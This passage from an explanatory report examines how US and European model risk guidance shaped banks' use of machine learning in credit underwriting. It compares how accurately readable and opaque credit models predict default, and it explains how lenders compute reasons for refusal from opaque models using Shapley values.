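Much of the cost of validating a model depends on the model and very little on how much the bank lends with it. Suppose the tree model costs $600,000 a year more to validate than the scorecard, and reduces annual credit losses by 0.1% of the portfolio. It would save $2 million a year on a $2 billion portfolio, well above the extra cost, but only $200,000 on a $200 million portfolio, where the bank would do better with the scorecard. The agencies let smaller banks with simpler models do less, but this was little help to a small bank that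 wanted a complicated model.

Validation also caused delays. A validator who objects to the choice of data after the model is finished can send the developers back almost to the start. FinRegLab reports that many banks now let validators comment during development. This helps most with unfamiliar types of model, because developers can't easily predict the validator's objections.

### What lenders did

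FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, developed its framework with a working group of banks convened under an OCC programme. It reports that American financial institutions began using machine learning decades ago for tasks such as detecting fraud, but adopted it more slowly for underwriting, "particularly among banks". It attributes the slower adoption to regulatory and technical considerations. Familiarity with the models also varied widely among lenders, employees and supervisory staff, which made approval harder to predict.

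The banks that did adopt machine learning dealt with its opacity in two ways. Some limited the model, for example by keeping trees shallow, restricting the number of inputs or constraining how each input could affect the score. Supporters call such models "inherently interpretable", though FinRegLab cautions that the mathematics can still be complex. Other banks combined constraints with post-hoc explanation tools. FinRegLab says underwriting does not widely use generative models or models that keep learning while in use, because banks worry they could not manage the risks effectively.

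This evidence comes from large banks that build machine learning models in house, so it is more useful for understanding how banks willing to use such models handled the guidance than why others held back. It also doesn't include the number of banks in either group.

British figures are more precise but less specific to lending. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 118 financial firms, three-quarters of which used AI. 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought some of it from outside suppliers. The survey included insurers and asset managers and counted every use of AI, so it does not show how many lenders approved loans with machine learning. It suggests that many firms will use a model before they fully understand it if the stakes are low enough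 or supervisors allow it.

In March 2021 five federal agencies asked lenders and others how they used AI, including in underwriting (regreport.info, *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention*, 2021). Some banks feared that such a request could hold back promising credit models that were hard to explain, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

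By 2025 the industry's trade groups wanted the guidance itself changed. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, wrote to the White House asking the government to clarify how model risk guidance applied to AI and to train agency staff to "alleviate ungrounded concerns" (CBA, 2025). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The tools it listed were for fraud detection, cybersecurity and risk management, so these complaints are weak evidence that the guidance kept better credit models out of use.

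Banks are the most thoroughly supervised American lenders and were the slowest to adopt machine learning for underwriting, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the guidance had an effect. But they also tend to have older computer systems and customers with long credit histories, for whom a scorecard already works well. The guidance probably slowed them down, though it is hard to say by how much.

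### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The main differences are:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring it | Examiners often treated it as binding | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, scaled to size and complexity | Mainly those with assets over $30 billion |
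| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on theory | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and many fixed rules are out |
| Conceptual soundness | Support from research and industry practice | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

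The change in legal force may matter most. The 2011 document was also only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A bank with a good legal argument for not following it might still have complied to avoid a dispute with its examiner. The 2026 guidance rules out criticism for non-compliance alone. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, so a bank that loses heavily on a model nobody understood could still face action.

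The 2011 guidance applied, as appropriate, to every banking organisation the Fed supervised, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The new guidance covers banks below the $30 billion line only in some situations, such as when they have many complex models. The bank with the $200 million portfolio in the earlier example might therefore fall outside the guidance if it used a scorecard, but within it if it bought several tree models. So the new guidance still places some extra burden on banks that use complex models, though a much lighter one than in 2011.

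The most important change for readability is in how the guidance treats conceptual soundness. The agencies now accept that evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Priya would no longer need to look for research to support 1,600 combinations of inputs. She could examine the trees with Shapley values, or compare their predictions with the scorecard's and investigate the applicants whose predictions differ most.

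Of these two options, only an interpretability measure describes how the model uses its inputs, and that description may not be faithful. Benchmarking shows only whether two models give similar answers. The 2011 guidance also recommended benchmarking, but as part of ongoing monitoring, and it warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". A scorecard is also an awkward benchmark for a tree model. A bank adopts the tree model because it disagrees with the scorecard about some applicants, and the comparison can't show which model is right about them until the loans have had time to go bad.

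The narrower definition of a model could also favour very simple systems, because it leaves out rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender that refuses anyone with two missed payments because its managers have always done so may not be using a "model". A rule list that an algorithm has fitted to data probably still counts as one. The exclusion exempts the most readable systems from the guidance, but also some that nobody has tested.

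The agencies also loosened the rules on independence and timing. They now judge a validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation, and they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care. In 2011 they allowed for incomplete validation mainly where a bank lacked data, and asked the bank to add compensating controls.

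In the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, Bulletin 1997-24, and an appendix on the safety and compliance issues they raise. Bulletin 1997-24 predated the general model guidance by 14 years and was the only item on the OCC's list of rescissions devoted to credit scoring. Examiners can still apply the consumer protection laws, but they no longer have this guidance specific to scorecards.

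It will be hard to tell from banks' behaviour how much the old guidance mattered. Banks were already moving towards machine learning when the agencies withdrew the guidance, and the tools for explaining such models were improving, so some of the models that appear after April 2026 would have appeared anyway. A bank that keeps its scorecard may do so because scorecards make it easier to give reasons in refusal letters.

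### AI outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary machine learning, including Priya's trees, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing. They left banks to work out suitable controls for these under their general risk management, and promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July the request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

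On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it lists include credit decisions. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks could classify systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move money might need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

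Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework in which explainability is one of about nine factors a bank might consider when it classifies a system. Others include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, but it reminds examiners that a bank's legal duties stay the same when it uses AI, and that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

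Supervisors' questions have moved in the same direction. By June 2026 they had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In July Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to Campbell's *Fed's Bowman* (2026). By October three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). A bank could answer most of these questions about what a system might do without being able to read the model.

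### European capital models

European supervisors have addressed complexity more directly, at least in the models that banks use to calculate capital. A bank allowed to use its own estimates of default risk can hold less capital if those estimates are lower, so supervisors have a strong reason to understand how the bank produced them.

In a November 2021 discussion paper, the European Banking Authority recommended that banks avoid needless complexity in these models. It advised against including inputs that add no significant predictive information, using unstructured data where conventional data would predict about as well, or choosing a very complex method where a simpler one gives similar results. The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects such models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify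 their complexity.

In effect, the bank must measure the legibility tax and show that it is large. If Priya worked for a European bank and wanted to use the trees for capital calculations, she would also have to build a good scorecard, test both on the same data, and show that the trees performed better by enough to justify the loss of clarity. The American guidance of 2011 also called for comparisons with alternatives, but a bank willing to pay for validation could use a complex model without showing that it was better by any particular margin.

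A weakness of the European test is that the bank chooses the simple model for comparison. A bank that wants approval for its trees has little reason to spend months improving the scorecard that the trees have to beat. The supervisor would need to check the simple model as closely as the complex one.

The test can also affect lending decisions. European law requires the ratings behind a bank's capital calculation to play an essential role in approving credit, so a bank cannot produce them only for its supervisor. A bank that uses a readable model for capital may therefore find it awkward to approve loans with a very different one, even though the demand to justify complexity applies only to the capital model.

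## How much accuracy readable credit models give up

European banks may find it hard to justify complex capital models, because a carefully built readable model usually predicts almost as well on the data lenders have traditionally used. In several tests on consumer credit, the readable model's AUC was less than 0.01 below the opaque model's. However, some of these tests come from companies that sell readable scores, and none covers raw bank transaction records, where opaque models may have a larger advantage.

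### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released a set of loan records and challenged researchers to predict who would default and to explain their models. It ran the contest with Google and academics from five universities, according to the trade website insideARM. The records covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house. Entrants used 23 variables from each person's credit file to predict whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half fell that far behind, far more than in ordinary lending. FICO also asked for monotonic constraints on several variables, so that a longer credit history, for example, could not raise someone's predicted risk.

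The contest did not require a readable model, but Rudin's group at Duke University built one anyway. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, divided the 23 variables into 10 groups, such as past delinquency and length of credit history. Their model works in three steps:

1. It cuts each variable into ranges and gives points for each range. One variable is an "external risk estimate", on which a low number means high risk. Someone with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points.
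2. It adds up the points in each group and converts the total into a probability of default, using that group alone.
3. It multiplies the 10 probabilities by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a final probability.

If r₁ to r₁₀ are the group probabilities, α₁ to α₁₀ the weights and b a constant, the last step is:

final probability = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

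No weight can be negative, so a higher risk in one group can never lower the final probability.

In a fuller account, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the team compared the model with more than a dozen alternatives. They trained each one on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with a different tenth held back. These are some of the average results (XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees):

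| Model | AUC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer readable model | 0.806 | 73.8% |
| One large scorecard | 0.805 | 73.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 73.2% |
| Best neural network | 0.800 | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 69.7% |
| Winning entry, a set of yes-or-no rules | 0.621 | 71.1% |

The readable model's lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy. The plain scorecard did just as well, so the two-layer design made the model easier to inspect but not noticeably more accurate.

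Careful preparation of the data mattered more than the choice of model. All the models in the table except the winning entry used the ranges the Duke team created. When XGBoost used the original variables, its AUC was only 0.782. Someone who compared the readable model with that version of XGBoost would have attributed to readability an advantage that came mostly from the ranges.

The team may also have tuned some of the opaque models poorly. Its random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worse than a single tree, which is unusual. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, provide a useful check because they had no contest entry to defend and searched for good settings for each opaque model. They built a traditional 16-variable scorecard and compared it with boosted trees, random forests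 and two programs that look for a good model automatically. The complex models were only slightly better than the scorecard. The best model was a logistic regression that fitted a smooth curve to each continuous variable. It is also interpretable, because it is a sum of one-variable curves.

The winning entry came from IBM. FICO chose it partly because a data scientist found its explanations useful and could get through them quickly. IBM's model predicted the outcome correctly almost as often as the Duke model but was far worse at ranking applicants, because it gave only a yes or a no. That might not matter to a lender that only wanted to accept or refuse people, but a lender that set interest rates by risk would lose a lot by using it. So readable models can differ widely in how much predictive performance they give up.

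The contest was a less demanding test than it seems because the contestants were given an external risk estimate, a single number in which another model had already combined many signs of risk. This probably narrowed the accuracy gap between simple and complex models. It also limits how readable the Duke model is, since an applicant can see how many points the estimate contributed but not how it was calculated.

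### Why many models do equally well

Chen and colleagues expected a readable model to do well because each of the 23 variables already meant something. In a credit file, analysts have already turned the raw records into quantities such as the share of accounts never in arrears. A neural network that recognises photographs, by contrast, has to learn which patterns of pixels matter.

Rudin argues more generally that many different models may come close enough to the best possible accuracy for a lender to accept, and that the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Noise increases their number. Some borrowers default because they later fall ill or lose their job, which nothing in a credit file can reveal in advance. This limits the accuracy of every model, and models of quite different kinds can come close to the limit. In an interview with Gulan, Rudin said that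 simpler models often do just as well when outcomes are hard to predict, and that there is no evidence of a trade-off in high-stakes settings.

The second claim is too strong. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes tests on nearly 100 datasets. In 70% of cases, a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. That supports Rudin's general argument, but the more explainable model was less accurate in the other 30%.

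The argument also depends on the size of ε. A lender with millions of customers might care about a difference that a statistician would call negligible, and the FICO contest's dataset was too small to reveal one. Bücker and colleagues tested their models on about 2,600 people, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 0.01 in each AUC. Detecting a smaller gap reliably would take a much larger dataset.

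The tests on larger datasets suggest that even when a good readable model exists, finding it can take a lender a lot of skilled work.

### Tests on larger lending data

FICO's *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers* (2018) compared the company's own scorecards with machine learning models on a nationally representative sample of millions of credit files. All the models used the same data and variables. On credit card accounts, the FICO Score and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.901, and boosted trees had 0.905. The KS statistic, which is the largest difference at any cut-off between the share of defaulters refused and the share of repayers refused, was 63.2 for the scorecards and 64.3 for the boosted trees.

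FICO sells scorecards, so it had a reason to want a small accuracy gap. But it had millions of files and used the same variables for every model, which makes this one of the most informative comparisons available. The scorecards took about 800 hours of work to build, compared with 40 for the boosted trees, so the main drawback of readability in this case was the extra labour.

The FICO Score is also an unusually sophisticated readable model. It divides people into 13 groups, such as those with short credit histories and those with serious past problems, and uses a different scorecard for each. Fahner, a scientist at FICO, writes in *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score* that it is easy to show that machine learning greatly improves on a very simple model, and that some companies do this as a marketing tactic. He adds that some of his colleagues were disappointed by how little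 it improved on their own model.

A less carefully chosen baseline can produce a much larger gap. On American credit reports, a deep learning model reached an AUC of about 0.91, compared with about 0.85 for a conventional credit score. But the score was an existing commercial product, not a model rebuilt for the test with the same variables and recent data. The six-point gap therefore includes the benefits of newer data and a newly built model, as well as any benefit from using an opaque one.

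*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these tests on American mortgages, also found that machine learning predicted better than traditional statistical models. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, the data covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. Fuster and colleagues concluded that the better predictions would probably let lenders approve more people in every demographic group, but might raise average prices for African-American and Hispanic borrowers.

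Banks may gain more from machine learning in their capital calculations than in their lending. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites estimates, apparently from Bank of Spain research, that it could cut regulatory capital by 12.4% to 17%. Loan losses would not necessarily fall by as much. Required capital rises with a borrower's predicted risk, but less and less steeply. Suppose a bank predicts a 2% risk of default for each of two borrowers, and a better model predicts 1% for one and 3% for the other. The bank still expects the same number of defaults, but it needs less capital. Banks therefore have a reason to want finer predictions even where they would make the same loans.

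### What a small gap is worth

A large lender might still make money from a gap as small as FICO's 0.004. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a year, 5% of whom would default. It approves the safest 80%, lends each $10,000, and loses $6,000 on every default.

To convert AUC into defaults, the lender also needs to know how the scores of defaulters and repayers are spread. Suppose they follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then:

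AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.901 corresponds to d = 1.82 and an AUC of 0.905 to d = 1.85. The assumption seems reasonable, because it implies KS values of 63.7 and 64.6, close to the 63.2 and 64.3 that FICO measured. The results are:

| | Scorecards | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| Defaults among 80,000 loans | 976 | 933 |
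| Losses from default | $5.86 million | $5.60 million |

The boosted trees save about $250,000 a year, or 0.03% of the $800 million lent. The lender could instead accept the same 976 defaults and approve about 770 more people who would repay.

In the earlier example of a bank validator, a tree model cost $600,000 a year more to validate than a scorecard. At that price, this lender would be better off with scorecards until it was lending about $1.9 billion a year. A lender with riskier applicants or larger losses on each default would break even at a lower lending volume.

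The choice of baseline affects the result much more. If the same lender went from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91, it would avoid more than 600 defaults and save about $3.7 million a year. A bank with an old scorecard could easily use a figure like this to justify an opaque model, when a better scorecard might have saved most of the money.

### What monotonic constraints forbid and cost

Credit companies have made flexible models more acceptable by preventing behavior that customers would find absurd. FICO simulated people paying down their credit card debt. The FICO Score didn't fall for any of them, but unconstrained boosted trees gave 9.2% a lower score. Fahner says these drops were very slight.

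A monotonic constraint prevents this. When a program builds a constrained tree, it rejects any split that would predict lower risk for people with higher card balances, and it stops later splits from reversing the effect. If higher balances do mean higher risk, the constraint removes only noise. But it also keeps the model from capturing real patterns in which risk falls and then rises. For example, people who use an average share of their credit limit may be lower risk than people who use very little or most of it.

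FICO measured how much such constraints reduced accuracy for people whose files contained too little for an ordinary credit score but did contain some negative information. Its constrained scorecards had an AUC of 0.639. Without the constraints, the scorecards reached 0.645, and unconstrained boosted trees reached 0.647. So about three-quarters of the gap between the constrained scorecards and the trees came from the constraints, and the rest came from the scorecard's simpler form.

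In the FICO challenge, constraints did not appear to reduce accuracy. The Duke team's large scorecard had an AUC of 0.805 with the constraints, while an ordinary logistic regression on the same ranges had 0.801 without them. Both tests applied the constraints to scorecards, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by constraining boosted trees, which might have learned more of the patterns that the constraints forbid.

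Several hundred constrained trees are still too complicated for an applicant to follow, and so is NeuroDecision, a constrained neural network from the credit bureau Equifax. In a neural network, an input such as the amount past due affects the score along many paths through intermediate units, and some paths can raise the score while others lower it. In NeuroDecision, the combined effect of all the paths must have the expected direction for every consumer. Equifax can therefore promise that someone who improves on a listed factor will never get a worse score because of it. But the network can still combine its inputs in ways too complicated for an applicant to check by hand.

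In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested NeuroDecision on a sample of 45,000 personal-loan customers from a European lender. It had a Gini of 0.421 with 30 variables, while an unconstrained XGBoost model had 0.424 with 80. The difference equals only 0.0015 of AUC. The test didn't isolate the constraint's effect on accuracy, because the models had different designs and different numbers of variables, but it shows that the lender could use a constrained model with 50 fewer variables and lose almost no accuracy.

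McBurnett and colleagues, who work for Equifax, also argue that constraints improve predictions once a model is in use. Developers have to wait about two years to see who defaults, so they always train new models on data from an older economy. The team reports that unconstrained networks beat NeuroDecision on the data used to build them but did worse on later data in every test it had run. Equifax has an obvious interest in this result, but it is plausible because a flexible model can fit patterns from one period that do not recur. If it is generally true, tests on borrowers from the same period as the training data overstate how much accuracy readable models give up. The FICO challenge cannot settle the question because it had no later borrowers to test on.

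Applicants whom lenders refused in the past create a similar problem. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so a model has to predict this from people who did get loans. FICO warns that flexible models make inconsistent predictions about people unlike those in their training data. An opaque model could therefore be more accurate than a readable one on past borrowers but less accurate on the full range of new applicants.

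### Additive models with a few interactions

An ordinary scorecard would have handled the earlier case of Nina badly, because her missed payment mattered much more when her card balance was high. The explainable boosting machine, one of the two readable designs that Schwartz and colleagues tested, can deal with this. It gives each variable its own curve and can also add a small number of terms for pairs of variables:

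score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The program learns the curves by cycling through the variables many thousands of times, making a small correction to one curve at a time. Anyone can then plot each curve, or draw each pair of variables as a grid. Nina's risk would be a base of 4 percentage points, plus 2 for the card balance, 2 for the missed payment and 10 for having both, which makes 18. The model can represent this exactly, but cannot represent an effect that appears only when three things are true at once.

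Such a model stays readable only if it has few terms. Ten variables can form 45 pairs, but 87 can form 3,741. Schwartz and colleagues therefore started with an XGBoost model of loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and used Shapley values to find the 10 most important of its 87 variables. They then trained readable models on those 10, which performed comparably to the full XGBoost model. Their second readable design, penalised logistic tree regression, adds yes-or-no conditions from very small trees to an ordinary logistic regression.

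FICO also uses opaque models to build readable ones. In the method Fahner describes, analysts first train the best machine learning model they can and use it to score everyone in the data. A second program then divides people into groups and builds a constrained scorecard for each, fitted to reproduce the first model's scores. This is easier than predicting defaults directly because the scores are less noisy than the outcomes. Two people with a 10% risk may have different outcomes by chance, but the first model gives them the same score. FICO claims that the conversion loses very little information. It used this method for a British score and says its accuracy is close to that of the machine learning model.

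The bank Wells Fargo has developed models of its own, including additive index models. These draw a curve for a weighted sum of several variables:

score = h₁(weighted sum 1) + h₂(weighted sum 2) + …

One curve might depend on 0.6 times the card balance plus 0.4 times the number of missed payments. The variables can interact, but only through the sums. A specialist could still understand a model with three or four sums, though a sum of twenty variables would have no obvious meaning. The Duke team objected that Wells Fargo's published version did not seem to include monotonic constraints, which the team considered necessary for lending. The team did not include the design in its own tests, so the FICO challenge results give no estimate of how much accuracy it would lose.

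Simplification can also go too far. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a readable equation for predicting loan defaults and progressively simplified it. They scored each version by PR-AUC, which is higher when a model finds rare defaults without raising many false alarms. On their largest loan dataset, random scoring would get about 0.10. The original equation, with 42 variables, got 0.886, and a version with about seven got 0.885. But when they turned the seven variables into a points table, the figure fell to 0.329.

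That result applies to crude points tables and should not worry anyone with a good scorecard. Lumadjeng and colleagues split each variable at its midpoint into just "high" and "low", whereas Bücker and colleagues usually gave each variable three or more ranges and adjusted them by hand. The loan data also included facts that a lender learns only after making the loan, such as the total interest received, so the high scores do not show how well anyone could predict defaults among new applicants. On a separate dataset of 30,000 borrowers, the points table lost much less, with the score falling from 0.380 to 0.303.

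### New data or a freer model

Companies often introduce a more flexible model and a new data source together, then credit the model with the whole improvement. FICO's two tests suggest that the data can matter far more. Its scorecards and boosted trees both had AUCs of about 0.90 on full credit files and below 0.65 on the sparse files. The two groups of people differed in other ways, but switching to boosted trees raised the AUC on the sparse files by only 0.008, so the more flexible model could not make up for the missing information.

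Chris Yasko, a vice president of Equifax's data science lab, made a similar point in an interview with Conlan (2020), in *Q&A*. Analysts have spent decades extracting information from credit files with logistic regression, so Yasko advised lenders to be sceptical of anyone who promised a 20% improvement with that data. He expected machine learning to help more with alternative data and in countries with less developed credit files.

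A more flexible model can also gain accuracy by inferring information that a lender has deliberately left out. Fuster and colleagues distinguish this from finding real relationships between the permitted variables and default. For example, if a lender removes ethnicity from its data, a flexible model might still infer much of it from a combination of location, income and loan type. If some of the gain comes from this, a readable model that cannot do the same will look less accurate, although the lender may be glad to lose that part of the accuracy.

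Raw transaction histories could widen the gap for a different reason. A bank statement is a list of dates, amounts and payees, and a scorecard can't use it until someone turns it into variables, such as the average balance before payday. An analyst may miss patterns in the order or timing of payments, but a neural network can learn from the list itself. Bücker and colleagues expect machine learning to do better as lenders use more transaction data, because preparing so many variables by hand will become slow and expensive. Rudin's argument would then apply less directly, because she assumes that the data already consist of meaningful variables.

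A lender could reduce this gap by using a neural network to find useful patterns and adding them to a scorecard, as Computer Weekly's *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk* recommends. This works well if an analyst can describe the pattern, for example "rent paid later each month". If nobody can, the scorecard might give 12 points for "transaction pattern 7", and the applicant could follow the addition without knowing what the points were for.

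## Computing reasons for refusal from opaque credit models

A lender that replaces its scorecard with several hundred decision trees no longer has points to compare when it writes a refusal letter. It must compute the reasons with a separate method, usually a form of Shapley value.

To explain a refusal, the lender finds the inputs that raised the applicant's estimated risk, then translates them into standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of residence". Lenders already grouped related inputs this way for simpler models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) points out that with complex models, a lender may have to compress hundreds or thousands of inputs into four phrases, which could lose much more information.

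Upstart and Zest AI are two of the best-known companies that offer lenders complex models with computed reasons for refusal. Upstart's partner banks use its machine learning model to approve and price loans. In 2017 the CFPB sent Upstart a no-action letter, meaning that the agency's staff did not plan at the time to recommend action against the model under ECOA. The letter did not establish that the reasons Upstart gave applicants were accurate. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the agency's review.

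Zest AI builds underwriting models for banks and other lenders. More than 600 of its models are in use, according to *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper in which the company defends its methods. Its tools adapt a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in the early 1950s for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. Researchers applied the formula to machine learning in 2017, and by 2020 they had a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for tree models. For neural networks, Zest uses a related method that measures how the score responds to small changes in each input.

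### The Wells Fargo procedure

Most vendors have published little detail about how they pick reasons. The fullest public account comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Group inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of overdue accounts.
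2. Choose a reference, which is a real or constructed applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Subtract the reference's log-odds of default from the refused applicant's. For a risk p, the log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 25% risk has log-odds of −1.1.
4. Divide this gap among the groups with Shapley values.
5. Give the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

The fourth step is easiest to see with two groups. Write f for the model's log-odds, D for the declined applicant's values and A for the approved reference's. Then:

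share of group 1 = ½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of group 1 when group 2 has the declined applicant's values, and the second is its effect when group 2 has the reference's values. The share is the average of the two. With more groups, the lender averages over more combinations and has to run the model once for each. Five groups need 32 runs and 20 groups need about a million, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

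They tested the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with 10 inputs modelled on credit bureau data. Their model was a neural network with monotonic constraints on six of the inputs. It had an AUC of 0.797 on new data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy in this test. The model refused anyone with a risk above 25%. The reference had the 75th-percentile value of every input and a risk of 1.6%. These are the results for two refused applicants:

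| Group of inputs | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation (share of credit limits in use) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The lender would tell the first applicant that the reasons were a short credit history and recent inquiries. It would tell the second that the main reason was overdue accounts, followed by a short history.

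Grouping made a difference to the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues treated all 10 inputs separately, three of the four largest shares belonged to different measures of overdue debt. A lender that gave those four inputs as its reasons would have told the applicant nearly the same thing three times.

The reference is harder to defend. The first applicant's log-odds was only 0.22 above the cut-off, while the reference's was 3.02 below it, so more than nine-tenths of the gap that the procedure divided up lay between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. The procedure mostly explained why the first applicant was not excellent, although a slightly lower risk would have been enough for approval.

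Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should sit close to the cut-off, because a refusal letter explains why someone did not qualify. This matches the comparison near the pass mark in the official commentary on Regulation B. Nair and colleagues include such a reference among their options, as the nearest point at which the model would approve the application. One drawback they see is that the position of the cut-off is itself an estimate. Another is that a lender using a different reference for each applicant may struggle to justify this to its customers.

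### Factors that matter only in combination

A reference near the cut-off leaves some problems unsolved. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A recent delinquency adds 3 whatever else is in the file, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

Suppose an applicant called Rosa has all four problems. Her log-odds are 9.5 above those of a reference applicant who has none. The delinquency gets a Shapley value of 3 and the inquiries 2.5. The short history and high utilisation share their joint effect equally, so each gets 2. A lender that gives two reasons will name the delinquency and the inquiries.

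To see what this does to Rosa, suppose also that her log-odds is 2.5 and that the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 25%. Fixing one problem at a time gives these results:

| Change to Rosa's file | Log-odds | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 92% | Refuse |
| Longer credit history | −1.5 | 18% | Accept |
| Lower utilisation | −1.5 | 18% | Accept |
| No delinquency | −0.5 | 38% | Refuse |
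| No inquiries | 0 | 50% | Refuse |

Changing either of the factors that the lender left out would have been enough to get her the loan. If her card issuer had reported the wrong balance, she would have no reason to check it. She could also get the loan by fixing both of the named factors, but she cannot tell from the letter that fixing only one would not be enough.

A lender that gave four reasons would avoid the problem here, because Rosa has only four adverse factors. A real file may have a dozen, and the lender can then still omit a factor that matters mainly in combination with others.

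Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by how much the risk falls when each one changes alone, as in the table, can also fail. Suppose a model adds the same penalty whether an applicant has a recent bankruptcy, a recent repossession, or both. If an applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give both factors a value of zero and the lender would mention neither. Shapley values would split the penalty between them. Zest AI also rejects the one-at-a-time method, which it calls "drop one", because it cannot account for interactions.

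Shapley values are a sensible way to divide up a score difference, but the law requires the principal reasons and does not define these as the largest shares.

### Changing the reference

Rosa's reasons also depend on which approved applicant the lender compares her with. Many people who only just qualify have short credit histories. Suppose the lender picks one with low utilisation, no delinquency and no inquiries. A short history affects the score only when utilisation is high, so this person has the same score as the original reference.

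| Factor | Share with long-history reference | Share with short-history reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With the new reference, utilisation moves to the top of the list, and the lender will name it along with the delinquency. Rosa and the model have not changed, and the gap is the same size. A rule requiring lenders to use references with a particular score would therefore not be enough to determine which reasons they give.

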